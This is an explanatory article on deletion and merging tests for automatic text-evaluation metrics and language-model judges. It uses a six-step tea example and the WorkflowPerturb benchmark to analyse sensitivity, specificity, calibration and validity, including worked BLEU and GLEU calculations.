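# How language-model judges and text-overlap metrics respond to deleted and merged content, and what this shows about their validity

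## What a deletion or merging test is

Deletion and merging tests check an automatic score for generated text. The tester takes a text that people have approved, damages a copy by a known amount, scores the damaged copy, and compares the change in score with the amount of damage. In a deletion test, the tester removes steps or facts. In a merging test, the tester joins several steps into one while trying to keep their content. Researchers call any deliberate, controlled change of this kind a perturbation.

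### Automatic scoring

Automatic scores exist because careful human reading takes too long. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) described this problem in machine translation, where developers changed their systems daily but a human evaluation could take weeks or months and had to be redone for each new version. It proposed collecting good human translations once and having a program measure how close each new machine translation came to them. The approved text is called the reference, and the text being evaluated is the candidate. A metric is the formula or program that computes a number from the two. In a deletion or merging test, the candidate is usually a damaged copy of the reference.

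The scores fall into four families. Word-overlap metrics, the best known of which is BLEU, count the words and short word sequences that the candidate shares with the reference. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore convert each word, in its context, into a list of numbers and measure how close the candidate's lists are to the reference's, so a synonym can raise the score. Order metrics such as Kendall's tau match the steps of the two texts and count how many pairs of steps come in the same order in both. The newest family is the language-model judge, a language model prompted to grade the candidate, usually against a written rubric. Some judges receive the candidate with the reference, and others receive it with only the source material.

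Research on text generation now relies heavily on these scores. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. Language-model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 but in 46% in 2025, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a judge's grades with human ones. The researchers also checked how often mentions of a metric in a sample of 50 papers came with a statement of the quality it was supposed to measure. Between 21% and 36% did, depending on the annotator.

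Researchers usually check a metric by having people rate a set of texts, scoring the same texts with the metric, and seeing how well the two rankings correlate. This is a reasonable check, but the result depends on which mistakes the sampled texts contain. If few of them omit a step, the metric's response to omitted steps hardly affects the result. A metric can also correlate well with human ratings and still have serious faults. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found that language-model judges had the strongest correlation with human ratings in their comparison, but that rewriting a text without adding anything of substance could still get it a higher grade from them.

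### An example: six steps for making tea

From here on, the reference is a short set of instructions. It has six steps of five words each and uses no word twice, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The table shows the reference and three altered copies.

| Text | Wording | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | fill the kettle with water / boil it for two minutes / put one teabag in mug / pour contents over this slowly / wait until colour turns dark / remove bag then add milk | 6 | 30 |
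| Deletion (step 4 gone) | fill the kettle with water / boil it for two minutes / put one teabag in mug / wait until colour turns dark / remove bag then add milk | 5 | 25 |
| Merge (steps 1 and 2 joined) | fill the kettle with water and boil it for two minutes / put one teabag in mug / pour contents over this slowly / wait until colour turns dark / remove bag then add milk | 5 | 31 |
| Paraphrase (step 5 reworded) | fill the kettle with water / boil it for two minutes / put one teabag in mug / pour contents over this slowly / let tea steep till brown / remove bag then add milk | 6 | 30 |

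Anyone following the version with the deletion never adds hot water to the mug, so they don't make tea. The merge keeps every instruction and adds only the word "and". The paraphrase replaces five words, but following it still produces the same tea.

### The logic of the test

If removing more content from a text does not lower its score, the score is not tracking content. Testing this way is attractive because nobody has to grade the texts. The tester damages a good text, shows a judge both versions, and counts the intact one as the right choice. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small study of language-model judges, calls this procedure gold-labelling by degradation. It used ten English texts, each damaged in five ways at two strengths, and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B picked the intact version in 81.5% of the comparisons where it picked either. Ten texts are too few to rank judges,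 but they are enough to show that a tester can produce an answer key with little effort.

Two papers brought the method into text evaluation. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) damaged one quality of a text at a time. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran stress tests and expected a text with 20% cut off to score below one with 10% cut off. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) later used graded tests on multi-step workflows in *WORKFLOWPERTURB*.

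There is some mathematics behind the expectation. Write X for the candidate, Y for the reference, and I(X;Y) for their mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about the other. Suppose someone makes a new candidate X′ by working on X alone, with no further access to Y. Then

I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data-processing inequality, on which Xu and colleagues build their theory of metrics. Deleting a step operates on X alone, so it cannot increase the information that the candidate shares with the reference. A metric that rises after a deletion must therefore be responding to something other than shared information. But the inequality concerns averages over many texts, and it allows the two sides to be equal. Deleting a step that merely repeats an earlier one could lose nothing, and joining two steps with "and" may lose nothing either. So the theorem rules out a rise in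 shared information under both deletion and merging, but on its own it gives no reason to expect a fall. To expect one, the tester must also assume that the missing step held something the remaining steps do not. This assumption plainly holds for step 4 in the tea example. For the merge, it is hard to see what would be missing, unless the division into steps is part of what matters.

The test is also better at exposing a bad metric than at confirming a good one. A metric whose score stays level when steps disappear has failed, whatever its other merits. A falling score meets only the minimum requirement, and it may have fallen for an irrelevant reason. Deleting step 4, for example, shortens the text by five words, so a metric that only counts words would drop from 30 to 25.

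### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Writers on metrics often ask whether a metric "responds to errors", which combines three questions that need separate answers: whether the score changes, whether it changes only for the right reason, and whether it changes by the right amount. Two toy scores illustrate the difference. Word survival is the share of the reference's 30 words that still occur in the candidate, and step count is the number of steps in the candidate divided by six.

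| Candidate | Word survival | Step count |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 25/30 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Merge | 30/30 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Paraphrase | 25/30 = 0.83 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

Sensitivity is the drop in a score divided by the increase in the perturbation rate, which is the share of steps affected. Both toy scores are 0.83 with one of the six steps deleted and 0.50 with three deleted. Each score falls by 0.33 as the share deleted rises by 0.33, so the sensitivity is 1. Kanda and colleagues compute the same kind of slope between nominal rates of 10% and 50%. Xu and colleagues use a weaker test, checking only whether the average score is significantly lower after the damage than before it. Both toy scores pass that test too, so they look equally excellent when judged by deletions alone.

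Word survival and step count differ in specificity, which is the extent to which a metric responds to one kind of change and not to others. Word survival gives both the ruined tea instructions and the reworded ones 0.83. Step count doesn't penalize the rewording, but it gives 0.83 both to the text with a step missing and to the text with two steps joined. Suppose a team inspects any output that scores below 0.9. If it uses word survival, it will inspect the harmless paraphrase. This is a false alarm, meaning a sound text that the metric flags as faulty. Testing more deletions would not have revealed this problem, so the tester has to include harmless edits too.

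*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the two requirements for language-model judges as probabilities. S is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged. R is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict. R resembles sensitivity but records only whether the verdict changes, and S measures the stability that specificity requires. A high S means very little on its own, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S.

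Chen and colleagues also prove that neither S nor R limits the other. The proof is simple, because a judge could keep its verdict with probability s on harmless edits and change it with probability r on the rest, for any s and r. They also tested seven real judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, using human annotators to determine which edits altered the right answer. With the cut-offs set to keep S at 0.90 or above, the judges had an S of 0.945 but an R of only 0.319, so they kept their verdict on about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it. Overclaiming in science is very different from missing steps in a procedure, so these figures do not carry over, but the reason for testing both kinds of edit still applies. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise pairs rewrites that should flip a judge's decision with changes of wording, spacing or length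 that should leave the score alone.

Calibration is the match between the size of a score drop and the size of the damage. A metric might fall from 1.00 to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 as one, two and three of the tea steps are deleted. It would rank the four texts correctly but be close to useless for deciding from a single score whether to release an output. Kanda and colleagues ask whether a fall from 0.90 to 0.84 reflects harmless rewording or the loss of something essential, and the score alone can't settle this. Even with no damage, a score can shift because of how the tester set up the comparison. Papineni and colleagues report that, on about 500 sentences, one human translator received a BLEU score of 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

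To measure calibration, a tester must first set a target score for each damaged text. The edit alone does not determine that score, because the harm done by a deletion depends on which step is lost. A target of 5/6 for the tea with one step deleted reflects only the fraction of the procedure that remains. Both toy scores are perfectly calibrated for deletions by that standard, but losing step 4 does not make the tea five-sixths as good. Sensitivity and specificity are less affected by this problem because they require only a judgement about whether a change matters, not how much.

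### Validity

The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations, which Shepard (2016) quotes, define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". On this definition, a metric's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. Word survival measures exactly how many of the reference's words remain. But if someone interprets its score of 0.83 as "a sixth of the instructions are missing", they are right about the deletion and wrong about the paraphrase.

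Construct validity is the usual term for validity when the thing being measured is abstract, such as completeness or reasoning ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for it. One of their recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. To meet that standard, a completeness metric's score must fall when steps go missing and stay the same when only the wording changes.

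Merging is the harder case because the right response depends on how the score is interpreted. Chen and colleagues point out that an edit is harmless or harmful only relative to a criterion. Smoothing out the tone of a passage, for example, is harmless if the criterion is accuracy and harmful if it is tone, so the size of an edit doesn't determine whether the score should drop. If a score is meant to show that the output contains everything the reference contains, the merged tea instructions should get full marks, and a drop to 0.83 is an error. If it is meant to show that the output divides the work as the approved procedure does, which could matter a good deal to software that carries out one operation per step, the drop is correct and word survival's score of 1.00 is the error.

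## How the damaged texts are made and what score they deserve

A label such as "30% deletion" doesn't specify precisely how much damage a text took or how far its score should fall. The construction of WorkflowPerturb, the benchmark that Kanda and colleagues built at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, shows why most clearly.

### Building the damaged workflows

The references come from WorFBench, an English-language benchmark for workflow generation. Each workflow is a set of steps in plain language, with arrows showing which steps must come before others, and most are chains without branches. Kanda and colleagues kept the 4,973 workflows with at least five steps. Their median length is six steps, 3,842 have five to seven, and only 13 have more than 20. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the long, branching procedures used in industry.

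Each reference has nine damaged copies, one for every combination of three perturbations and three nominal rates (10%, 30% and 50%), for a total of 44,757. The researchers chose the perturbations after seeing that workflows written by language models often left out steps, combined several into one, or worded them differently from the approved version. Rewording leaves the procedure intact, so it serves as the harmless edit needed to test specificity.

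OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the editing. Each request contained a worked example, the reference, and an instruction to remove, compress or paraphrase exactly N steps. The worked example for merging lists five steps for making coffee and includes an instruction to compress two of them. Its answer joins the first two steps, keeps the third, and joins the last two, leaving three steps. So "compressing two steps" means lowering the count by two, even though four of the original steps were merged. A merge that lowers the count by N involves between N + 1 steps, if they all go into one block, and 2N, if they go in pairs. A 50% merge of a six-step workflow can therefore alter all six steps, while a 50% deletion leaves three unchanged.

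It is less clear which steps GPT-4o removed. Kanda and colleagues say in one place that steps were dropped randomly and in another that the perturbations act on contiguous steps. The printed instruction specifies only how many steps to remove, so GPT-4o apparently chose which ones. The worked example for deletion may have influenced its choice, because the missing step there is the last of seven, storing the kettle. If GPT-4o copied that pattern, the benchmark contains more missing endings than random deletion would produce, and some metrics could well respond differently to a missing ending than to a missing middle.

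A program then counted the steps in each deletion and merge, and the changed steps in each paraphrase. On the first attempt, 17.7% of the deletions, 27.5% of the merges and 44.7% of the paraphrases failed this check. Each failed text went back to the model with a description of the error, up to three times, and then to a stronger model if it still failed. The researchers corrected by hand the four deletions that no model got right. An earlier version of the paper stated that all the variants passed automatic validation, but the later version reports a recount that flagged 175 mismatches in the step counts. Those texts make up 0.4% of the set, and leaving them out changes no average score by more than 0.0022.

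More importantly, counting steps cannot catch a merge that drops an action, because the result still has the right number of steps. To look for such cases, Kanda and colleagues read 90 variants, ten for each perturbation and rate, and found 89 sound. The exception was a 50% merge of instructions for sending a parcel, which kept the step of printing the shipping label but omitted the next one, sending the package or dropping it off. One failure among 30 merges is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to about 17%. All 90 variants also came from WikiHow, one of seven sources. An unknown share of what the benchmark counts as merging may therefore be deletion.

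### Nominal and actual rates

For a workflow with n steps and a nominal rate r, the number of steps to change is

N = max(1, ⌈n × r⌉),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. (The "max" never comes into play, because rounding up any positive number already gives at least 1.) With short texts the rounding has a large effect, as the share of steps in brackets shows.

| Steps in the reference | 10% nominal | 30% nominal | 50% nominal |
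|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) |
| 6 | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) | 3 (50%) |
| 7 | 1 (14%) | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 3 (30%) | 5 (50%) |
| 20 | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) |

A "10%" deletion removes one of the six steps in the tea instructions, or 17%. The formula rounds the number of edits up, so the actual rate is never below the nominal one and exceeds it by less than 1/n, where n is the number of steps. The excess can approach 20 percentage points for a five-step text but stays under 5 points for a 20-step one. One advantage of the five-step cut-off is that five is the shortest length at which the three nominal rates all produce different numbers of edits. With four steps, the 30% and 50% versions would both lose two.

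The averages for the whole benchmark show the same inflation. After deletion at the three nominal rates, the workflows have 5.5, 4.1 and 3.0 steps left on average. At the 10% rate, any workflow of up to ten steps loses exactly one, so the average before deletion must be about 6.5 steps. The actual deletion rates are therefore roughly 15%, 37% and 54%. These rates are calculated from rounded averages, not published, but the rounding error is too small to explain the gap between 15% and 10%.

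The three levels are also unevenly spaced. The average workflow loses another 1.4 steps between the 10% and 30% versions, but only 1.1 between the 30% and 50% versions. Step count, the toy score from the tea example, has a sensitivity of 1, so it would fall by 0.215 over the first interval and 0.169 over the second. Dividing both drops by the nominal 0.20 gives slopes of 1.08 and 0.85, which makes the metric look more sensitive to early damage when it reacts equally to both. A large difference between two such slopes is still informative, but a small one may come entirely from the rounding.

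### The target score

Kanda and colleagues set the target score for both deletion and merging at 1 minus the nominal rate, which gives 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. The target for paraphrases stays at 1.00 however many steps change. Because the deletion and merging targets use the nominal rate, the rounding problem affects them too. A score based on step count would average about 0.85, 0.63 and 0.46 on the deletions, so it would look slightly too severe at every level even though it was exactly right.

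The formula makes sense for deletion as a rough measure of how much is left. It is harder to accept for merging, where by design nothing is lost. Kanda and colleagues argue that it still applies because each step of a workflow often corresponds to one call to a software tool, so a step with two actions breaks the one-tool-per-step rule and no longer matches the approved plan.

How good this reason is depends on what happens when the workflow runs. If a program carries out only the first action in each step, every merge that lowers the step count by one loses one action. Merging then does exactly as much harm as deletion, and the target is right apart from rounding. If a program can read "fill the kettle with water and boil it for two minutes" and do both things, nothing is lost and the target should be 1.00. If a stricter program stops at the first step it can't parse, even 0.90 is too high.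 Kanda and colleagues did not run the workflows, because no common test environment could execute tasks from so many domains, so we can't tell from their data which case is typical.

The first case seems unlikely for much of the material, because WikiHow's instructions are written for people, and a person who reads "find the mug and pick it up" will do both. The researchers also distinguished merging from loss in their inspection. A merge passed only if it kept the original actions, and the parcel instructions failed because an action had disappeared. Yet a merge that passes has the same target score as a deletion of the same nominal size.

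*Judge Reliability Harness* makes the opposite assumption, that a reliable judge should leave the score unchanged when a response becomes more concise but keeps its factual content. A judge that gives full marks to the merged tea instructions would pass this test and miss the target in WorkflowPerturb, while one that deducts marks for the missing step boundary would do the reverse. The harness covers texts such as student essays, whose quality does not depend on how many lines they occupy.

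The next table gives the score that the two damaged tea texts deserve under five readings of what the score is for.

| What the score is meant to measure | Step 4 deleted | Steps 1 and 2 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Target in WorkflowPerturb (1 minus the nominal rate) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of the instructions still present | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Number of steps compared with the reference | 0.83 | 0.83 |
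| Share of the original steps still standing alone | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Whether following the text produces tea | 0 | 1 |

Any score from 0.67 to 1.00 is defensible for the merge, and the lowest comes from counting both joined steps as lost. Saying that a metric "over-penalizes" merging therefore assumes that one row gives the correct score. The rows agree more closely for deletion, except the last, which treats a missing step as ruining the whole procedure.

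### Steps that matter more than others

The formula also counts every step equally. One could instead give each step i a weight wᵢ for its importance and set the target at

T = 1 − (sum of the weights of the deleted steps) / (sum of all the weights).

With equal weights and k of n steps deleted, this becomes 1 − k/n. If the tester picks the k steps at random, each step has a k/n chance of being deleted, so the expected value of T is 1 − k/n whatever the weights are. Equal weighting is therefore correct on average, though it can be badly wrong for a particular text.

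The defence depends on two assumptions that are doubtful here. The first is that the deleted steps are chosen at random, which is uncertain if GPT-4o chose them. The second is that the harm adds up step by step, which is often untrue of a procedure. Taken literally, the tea instructions produce no tea if any of the first four steps (filling, boiling, adding the teabag, pouring) is missing, but they still produce some kind of tea without the last two. If one step is deleted at random, all four essential steps remain with probability 2/6, or 0.33. The probability is 1/15, or 0.07, for two deletions and zero for three. The benchmark's target scores for one, two and three deletions are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50.

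Kanda and colleagues stipulated the target scores without asking people to rate how bad each deletion was. Grading the importance of facts takes effort, but it has been done for clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built test notes for checking AI scribes, which are programs that draft a medical note from a recorded consultation. They graded a fact as critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change treatment or create a safety risk, supporting if an error would only weaken the record, and peripheral if an error would have no plausible clinical consequence. Of the 613 facts graded for the main evaluation, 166 were critical, 393 supporting and 54 peripheral, so deleting one at random would remove a critical fact about 27% of the time.

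Even these grades depend on how the graders work. When two generations of one company's model graded 171 items without written criteria, their Cohen's kappa was 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models from different companies, using a written rubric on 683 items, reached 0.662. The graders and items also differed, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that "importance" needs a definition before anyone can use it as a weight. A clinician with no other role in the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

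### Redundancy as an obstacle to deletion

A tester can delete a step from a numbered list by deleting its line. Deleting a fact from ordinary prose is harder because the fact may appear in several places. A finding in a clinical note, for example, may appear under the examination, again in the diagnosis, and as a basis for the plan, so removing one sentence doesn't remove the fact.

Fox and colleagues measured how common such repetition is. One model located every place in a note where each of 1,791 facts appeared, and a second model from a different company checked the list and amended the entries for 23% of the facts. In the final list, 574 facts (32.0%) appeared in more than one place. The share was higher among the points that the researchers had marked as easy for a scribe to get wrong, at 51.6% for critical points and 61.2% for supporting ones. Clinicians presumably repeat what they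 consider important, so many of the deletions that would matter most are the hardest to carry out.

The researchers then made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. A panel of models checked that the fact was gone from the whole note, that every deleted passage had stated it, that no other fact had been lost, and that the result still read naturally. Only 71 attempts (56.3%) passed. Of the 55 failures, some of which had more than one fault, 29 still contained the fact somewhere, 28 read as visibly cut, 18 had lost other information, and 15 had deleted some words that did not state the fact. The largest cause Fox and colleagues identified was badly chosen targets, such as a patient's entire "past surgical and medical history", which has no single location in the note. This mainly explains the last two kinds of failure, not the two most common ones.

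Deleting a fact also often requires further edits. The researchers planned 277 removals, including some that were supposed to leave a trace of the fact, and only 104 needed nothing beyond cutting the words out. Another 65 required repairs to the grammar or punctuation. In 77 cases, a neighbouring clause no longer made sense without the deleted words and had to be removed too. An edit meant to remove one fact can easily remove a little more, so a lower metric score may reflect the extra loss or the repair.

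Facts that appear only once are easier to remove, so a benchmark made only of complete deletions contains too few of the facts that careful writers repeat. Fox and colleagues therefore also kept the partial removals and labelled them by what was left. The omissions in their main evaluation consist of 150 complete removals, 86 that leave a fragment of the fact and 57 that leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note. A target score of 1 minus the share removed has no obvious value for the last group, because the note still contains the fact after its main statement is deleted.

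This problem also affects workflows, though less. If someone deletes "boil it for two minutes" from the tea instructions, the text still mentions filling a kettle and pouring its contents over a teabag, so a sensible reader would infer that the water should be boiled. A program that followed the text literally would leave the water cold. The checks in WorkflowPerturb confirm that a step was removed from the list, but they don't show whether the remaining text still conveys its content.

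### Other ways of grading damage

Researchers can test a metric without setting an exact target score. In the truncation tests of He and colleagues, a text with a longer cut at the end only has to score lower than one with a shorter cut. To put different kinds of damage on one scale, they used a noise ratio based on edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They divided the edit distance between the damaged and undamaged text by the length of the undamaged one, then averaged the results over all the texts. For a cut at the end, the ratio is the share of words removed, so it avoids the rounding problem that affects short workflows.

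The ratio measures how much a text was edited, not how much the edit harmed it. Counted in words, deleting step 4 of the tea instructions gives 5/30, or 0.17. Rewording step 5 also gives 0.17, because it takes five substitutions. Merging steps 1 and 2 gives only 1/30, or 0.03, for the added "and". A harmless paraphrase therefore scores the same as a ruinous deletion, and merging scores close to zero, whereas WorkflowPerturb counts merging and deletion equally and doesn't count paraphrasing at all. He and colleagues call the ratio a "crude proxy". It works well enough for ranking cuts of the same kind, but not for comparing a cut with a paraphrase.

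Their design differs from WorkflowPerturb in two more ways. First, a cut at the end usually breaks the text off in mid-sentence, so it loses fluency as well as content, and either loss could lower the score. WorkflowPerturb largely avoids this by deleting whole steps. Second, the undamaged candidate in their translation and summarization tests is a different human-written text from the reference, so the two share only part of their wording even before any damage. This is closer to normal use, where a system's output is never a copy of the reference with pieces missing. In WorkflowPerturb, every step that survives a deletion is supposed to match its original word for word, which makes the remaining text unusually easy to recognize.

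Another approach is to describe levels of damage in words and have a language model write a text for each level. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, asked three open-weight models to rewrite reference texts at levels from 0 to 5 and used the requested level as the label. In one of their question-answering prompts, level 0 is a paraphrase, level 1 permits slight simplification, level 2 omits something such as a name or date, levels 3 and 4 introduce minor and major factual errors, and level 5 is a confident but completely wrong answer. They checked whether a metric ranked the texts in this order, so the distance between levels had no effect on the result.

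The order itself does have an effect, and not everyone would agree that leaving out a detail is always less serious than getting one slightly wrong. That ranking is reasonable for a trivia question. In a clinical note, though, the rubric of Fox and colleagues classes omitting a drug allergy as critical, and few doctors would prefer that omission to a date that is off by a year.

For summaries, Eigler and colleagues defined the levels by the share of individual facts that should survive: 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. These resemble the target scores in WorkflowPerturb, with facts in place of steps. The prompt also requires the damaged summary to stay within 10% of the original's word count and forbids simply deleting sentences. A metric that only counts words would therefore barely change, although it would look sensitive in an ordinary deletion test. Keeping the length constant means replacing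 the missing facts with other text. At level 2 the replacement is generic filler, which is the nearest equivalent to a pure deletion. From level 3 upwards the prompt calls for swapped names and then outright contradictions, so a lower score at those levels reflects false statements as well as missing ones.

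## BLEU and GLEU: counting shared word sequences

BLEU and GLEU compare only wording, not what a step does or whether later steps depend on it. Anyone with the two texts can therefore predict by hand how a deletion or merge will affect the score. These predictions come close to what Kanda and colleagues measured, and they show that BLEU responds to missing steps mostly because deleting them shortens the text.

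### How BLEU is calculated

An n-gram is n consecutive words. "Fill the kettle with water" contains five 1-grams, four 2-grams (such as "fill the" and "the kettle"), three 3-grams and two 4-grams. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Simple precision has a loophole, which Papineni and colleagues illustrate with the candidate "the the the the the the the". Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", all seven words count as matches. Their solution is to clip the counts, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision falls from 7/7 to 2/7. With a single reference, the clipped precision for n-grams of length n is as follows, in the form that *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives:

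pₙ = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / Σ (count in candidate),

where both sums run over the different n-grams in the candidate.

Precision detects omissions poorly, because a text can leave out almost everything and still contain nothing wrong. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that consists only of "of the". Both words and the single 2-gram occur in one of the references, so its precision is perfect. The usual remedy is to add recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. They rejected this because BLEU allows several references, and a good translation uses only one of the available wordings. "I always invariably perpetually do" contains more of the words in their references than "I always do", but it is a worse translation.

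They used a brevity penalty instead. If c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

For "of the", the closest reference has 16 words, so the penalty is exp(−7), or less than 0.001. The full score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. This hardly ever happens over a large collection of translations, but a short text can easily share no 4-gram with its reference. Kanda and colleagues used code from the Python library NLTK, published by Lee, Li and colleagues in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*. They chose an option that replaces a match count of zero with 0.1. The option doesn't change any other counts, so it has no effect on a workflow that keeps even one four-word step intact.

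How the scores are combined matters more. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole collections of text. They added up the lengths and n-gram counts before computing a score, because penalizing each short sentence separately would be harsh. In a collection, a text that is five words too long can offset one that is five words too short. Kanda and colleagues instead computed a BLEU score for each workflow and averaged the scores, so every missing step incurs its own penalty. This is sensible for finding damaged workflows, but it is the use of BLEU that its designers tried to avoid.

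### GLEU, and two other metrics called GLEU

Google's translation researchers needed a score for single sentences because they were training a system by reinforcement learning, which rewards each output separately. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) introduced GLEU for this purpose. It pools all the n-grams of one to four words and counts the matches, M. Dividing M by the number of n-grams in the candidate, C, gives precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference, R, gives recall. GLEU is the smaller of the two:

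GLEU = min(M/C, M/R) = M / max(C, R).

GLEU has no separate length penalty. It equals recall when the candidate is shorter than the reference and precision when the candidate is longer, so missing text and surplus text both lower the score directly. Swapping the candidate and the reference does not change the score.

Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues proposed an unrelated metric for grammar correction, also called GLEU, in *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (2015). It needs the uncorrected original, the correction and the reference. Under the revised formula in *GLEU Without Tuning* (2016), a correction loses credit for n-grams that it should have changed but did not. A damaged workflow has no uncorrected original, so there is no obvious way to apply this metric to it. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) warns that people often cite the 2015 paper when they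 use the 2016 formula.

The first version of WorkflowPerturb cited the grammar metric in its main text and Google's in its appendix. The later version cites Google's and names the function that produced the scores, which NLTK documents as "Google-BLEU". Yari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) made a similar mistake in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, which cites a third GLEU, a 2007 measure of fluency, but describes Google's in its appendix. From here on, GLEU means Google's metric.

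### The tea instructions

The 30-word reference has 30 1-grams, 29 2-grams, 28 3-grams and 27 4-grams, for a total of 114. Deleting step 4 leaves 25 words and 94 n-grams. Every remaining word matches, but "mug" is now next to "wait", and no sequence spanning that join appears in the reference. One 2-gram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams therefore fail to match. The precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are 25/25, 23/24, 21/23 and 19/22, with a geometric mean of 0.932. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 30/25) = exp(−0.2) = 0.819, so BLEU is 0.932 × 0.819 = 0.763. GLEU is 88/114 = 0.772, because 88 of the reference's 114 n-grams are matched.

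The table shows the same calculation for three other edits.

| Edit | Precisions for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Brevity penalty | BLEU | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 deleted | 25/25, 23/24, 21/23, 19/22 | 0.819 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| Step 6 deleted | 25/25, 24/24, 23/23, 22/22 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Steps 1 and 2 joined with "and" | 30/31, 28/30, 26/29, 24/28 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Step 5 reworded | 25/30, 23/29, 21/28, 19/27 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.772 |

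Deleting the last step lowers BLEU less than deleting step 4 entirely because of where the cut falls, not because milk is optional in tea. A cut at the end creates no join, so all four precisions stay at 1 and BLEU equals the penalty, 0.819. Deleting the first step, which fills the kettle, gives the same score, and deleting any of the four middle steps gives 0.763.

Step length is a second irrelevant influence on the scores, which the example doesn't show because all its steps have five words. In a procedure for sending an email, deleting "press send" would lower the score much less than deleting a long sentence about choosing a font. In the weighted target score described earlier, this amounts to BLEU and GLEU implicitly weighting each step by its number of words. Word count is a poor measure of importance, though using it may do little harm when the steps have similar lengths.

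The first and last rows of the table are more worrying. A reader could still make tea from the reworded text but not from the text without step 4, yet their GLEU scores are identical and their BLEU scores differ by only 0.006. The GLEU scores match because replacing a middle step with the same number of entirely different words removes exactly the same reference sequences as deleting it, and GLEU measures only recall when a text is no longer than the reference.

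### Deletion in WorkflowPerturb

The formula for the brevity penalty gives a prediction for the whole benchmark. If a tester deletes a share d of the words, then c = (1 − d)r and

BP = exp(−d/(1 − d)).

At the mildest level, the average workflow shrinks from about 6.5 steps to 5.5. If steps are roughly equal in length, the penalty alone should be about exp(1 − 6.5/5.5) = 0.83 at that level, and about 0.56 and 0.31 at the other two. The next table compares these values with the averages that Kanda and colleagues report.

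| | 10% nominal | 30% nominal | 50% nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps left after deletion | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Predicted brevity penalty | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| BLEU after deletion | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GLEU after deletion | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| BLEU after merging | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| GLEU after merging | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| BLEU after paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
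| GLEU after paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The penalty accounts for about 79% of BLEU's fall from 1.00 at the mildest level, 92% at the next and 97% at the most severe. Penalties calculated from the nominal rates would be 0.89, 0.65 and 0.37, which would leave a sizeable part of the fall unexplained.

The rest of the drop in BLEU is about what broken sequences should cause. Dividing each BLEU score by its predicted penalty gives between 0.93 and 0.95, close to the 0.932 for the tea example with step 4 missing. If GPT-4o had always deleted the final steps, as in the example it was shown, no sequences would have been broken and BLEU would have roughly equalled the penalty. Averaging over workflows of different lengths explains a little of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. Many of the missing steps must therefore have come from the middle, unless GPT-4o also altered steps it was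 supposed to leave alone.

GLEU stays 0.04 or 0.05 below the share of steps left, again because deletions break up word sequences. It also falls at a nearly constant rate, by 1.00 per unit of actual deletion between the first two levels and by 0.99 between the last two. Kanda and colleagues report drops of 1.08 and 0.84 per unit of nominal deletion, which makes GLEU seem less responsive to heavier damage. This difference arises because the actual rates are unevenly spaced. For clean deletions, GLEU is therefore close to a direct measure of how much text is left.

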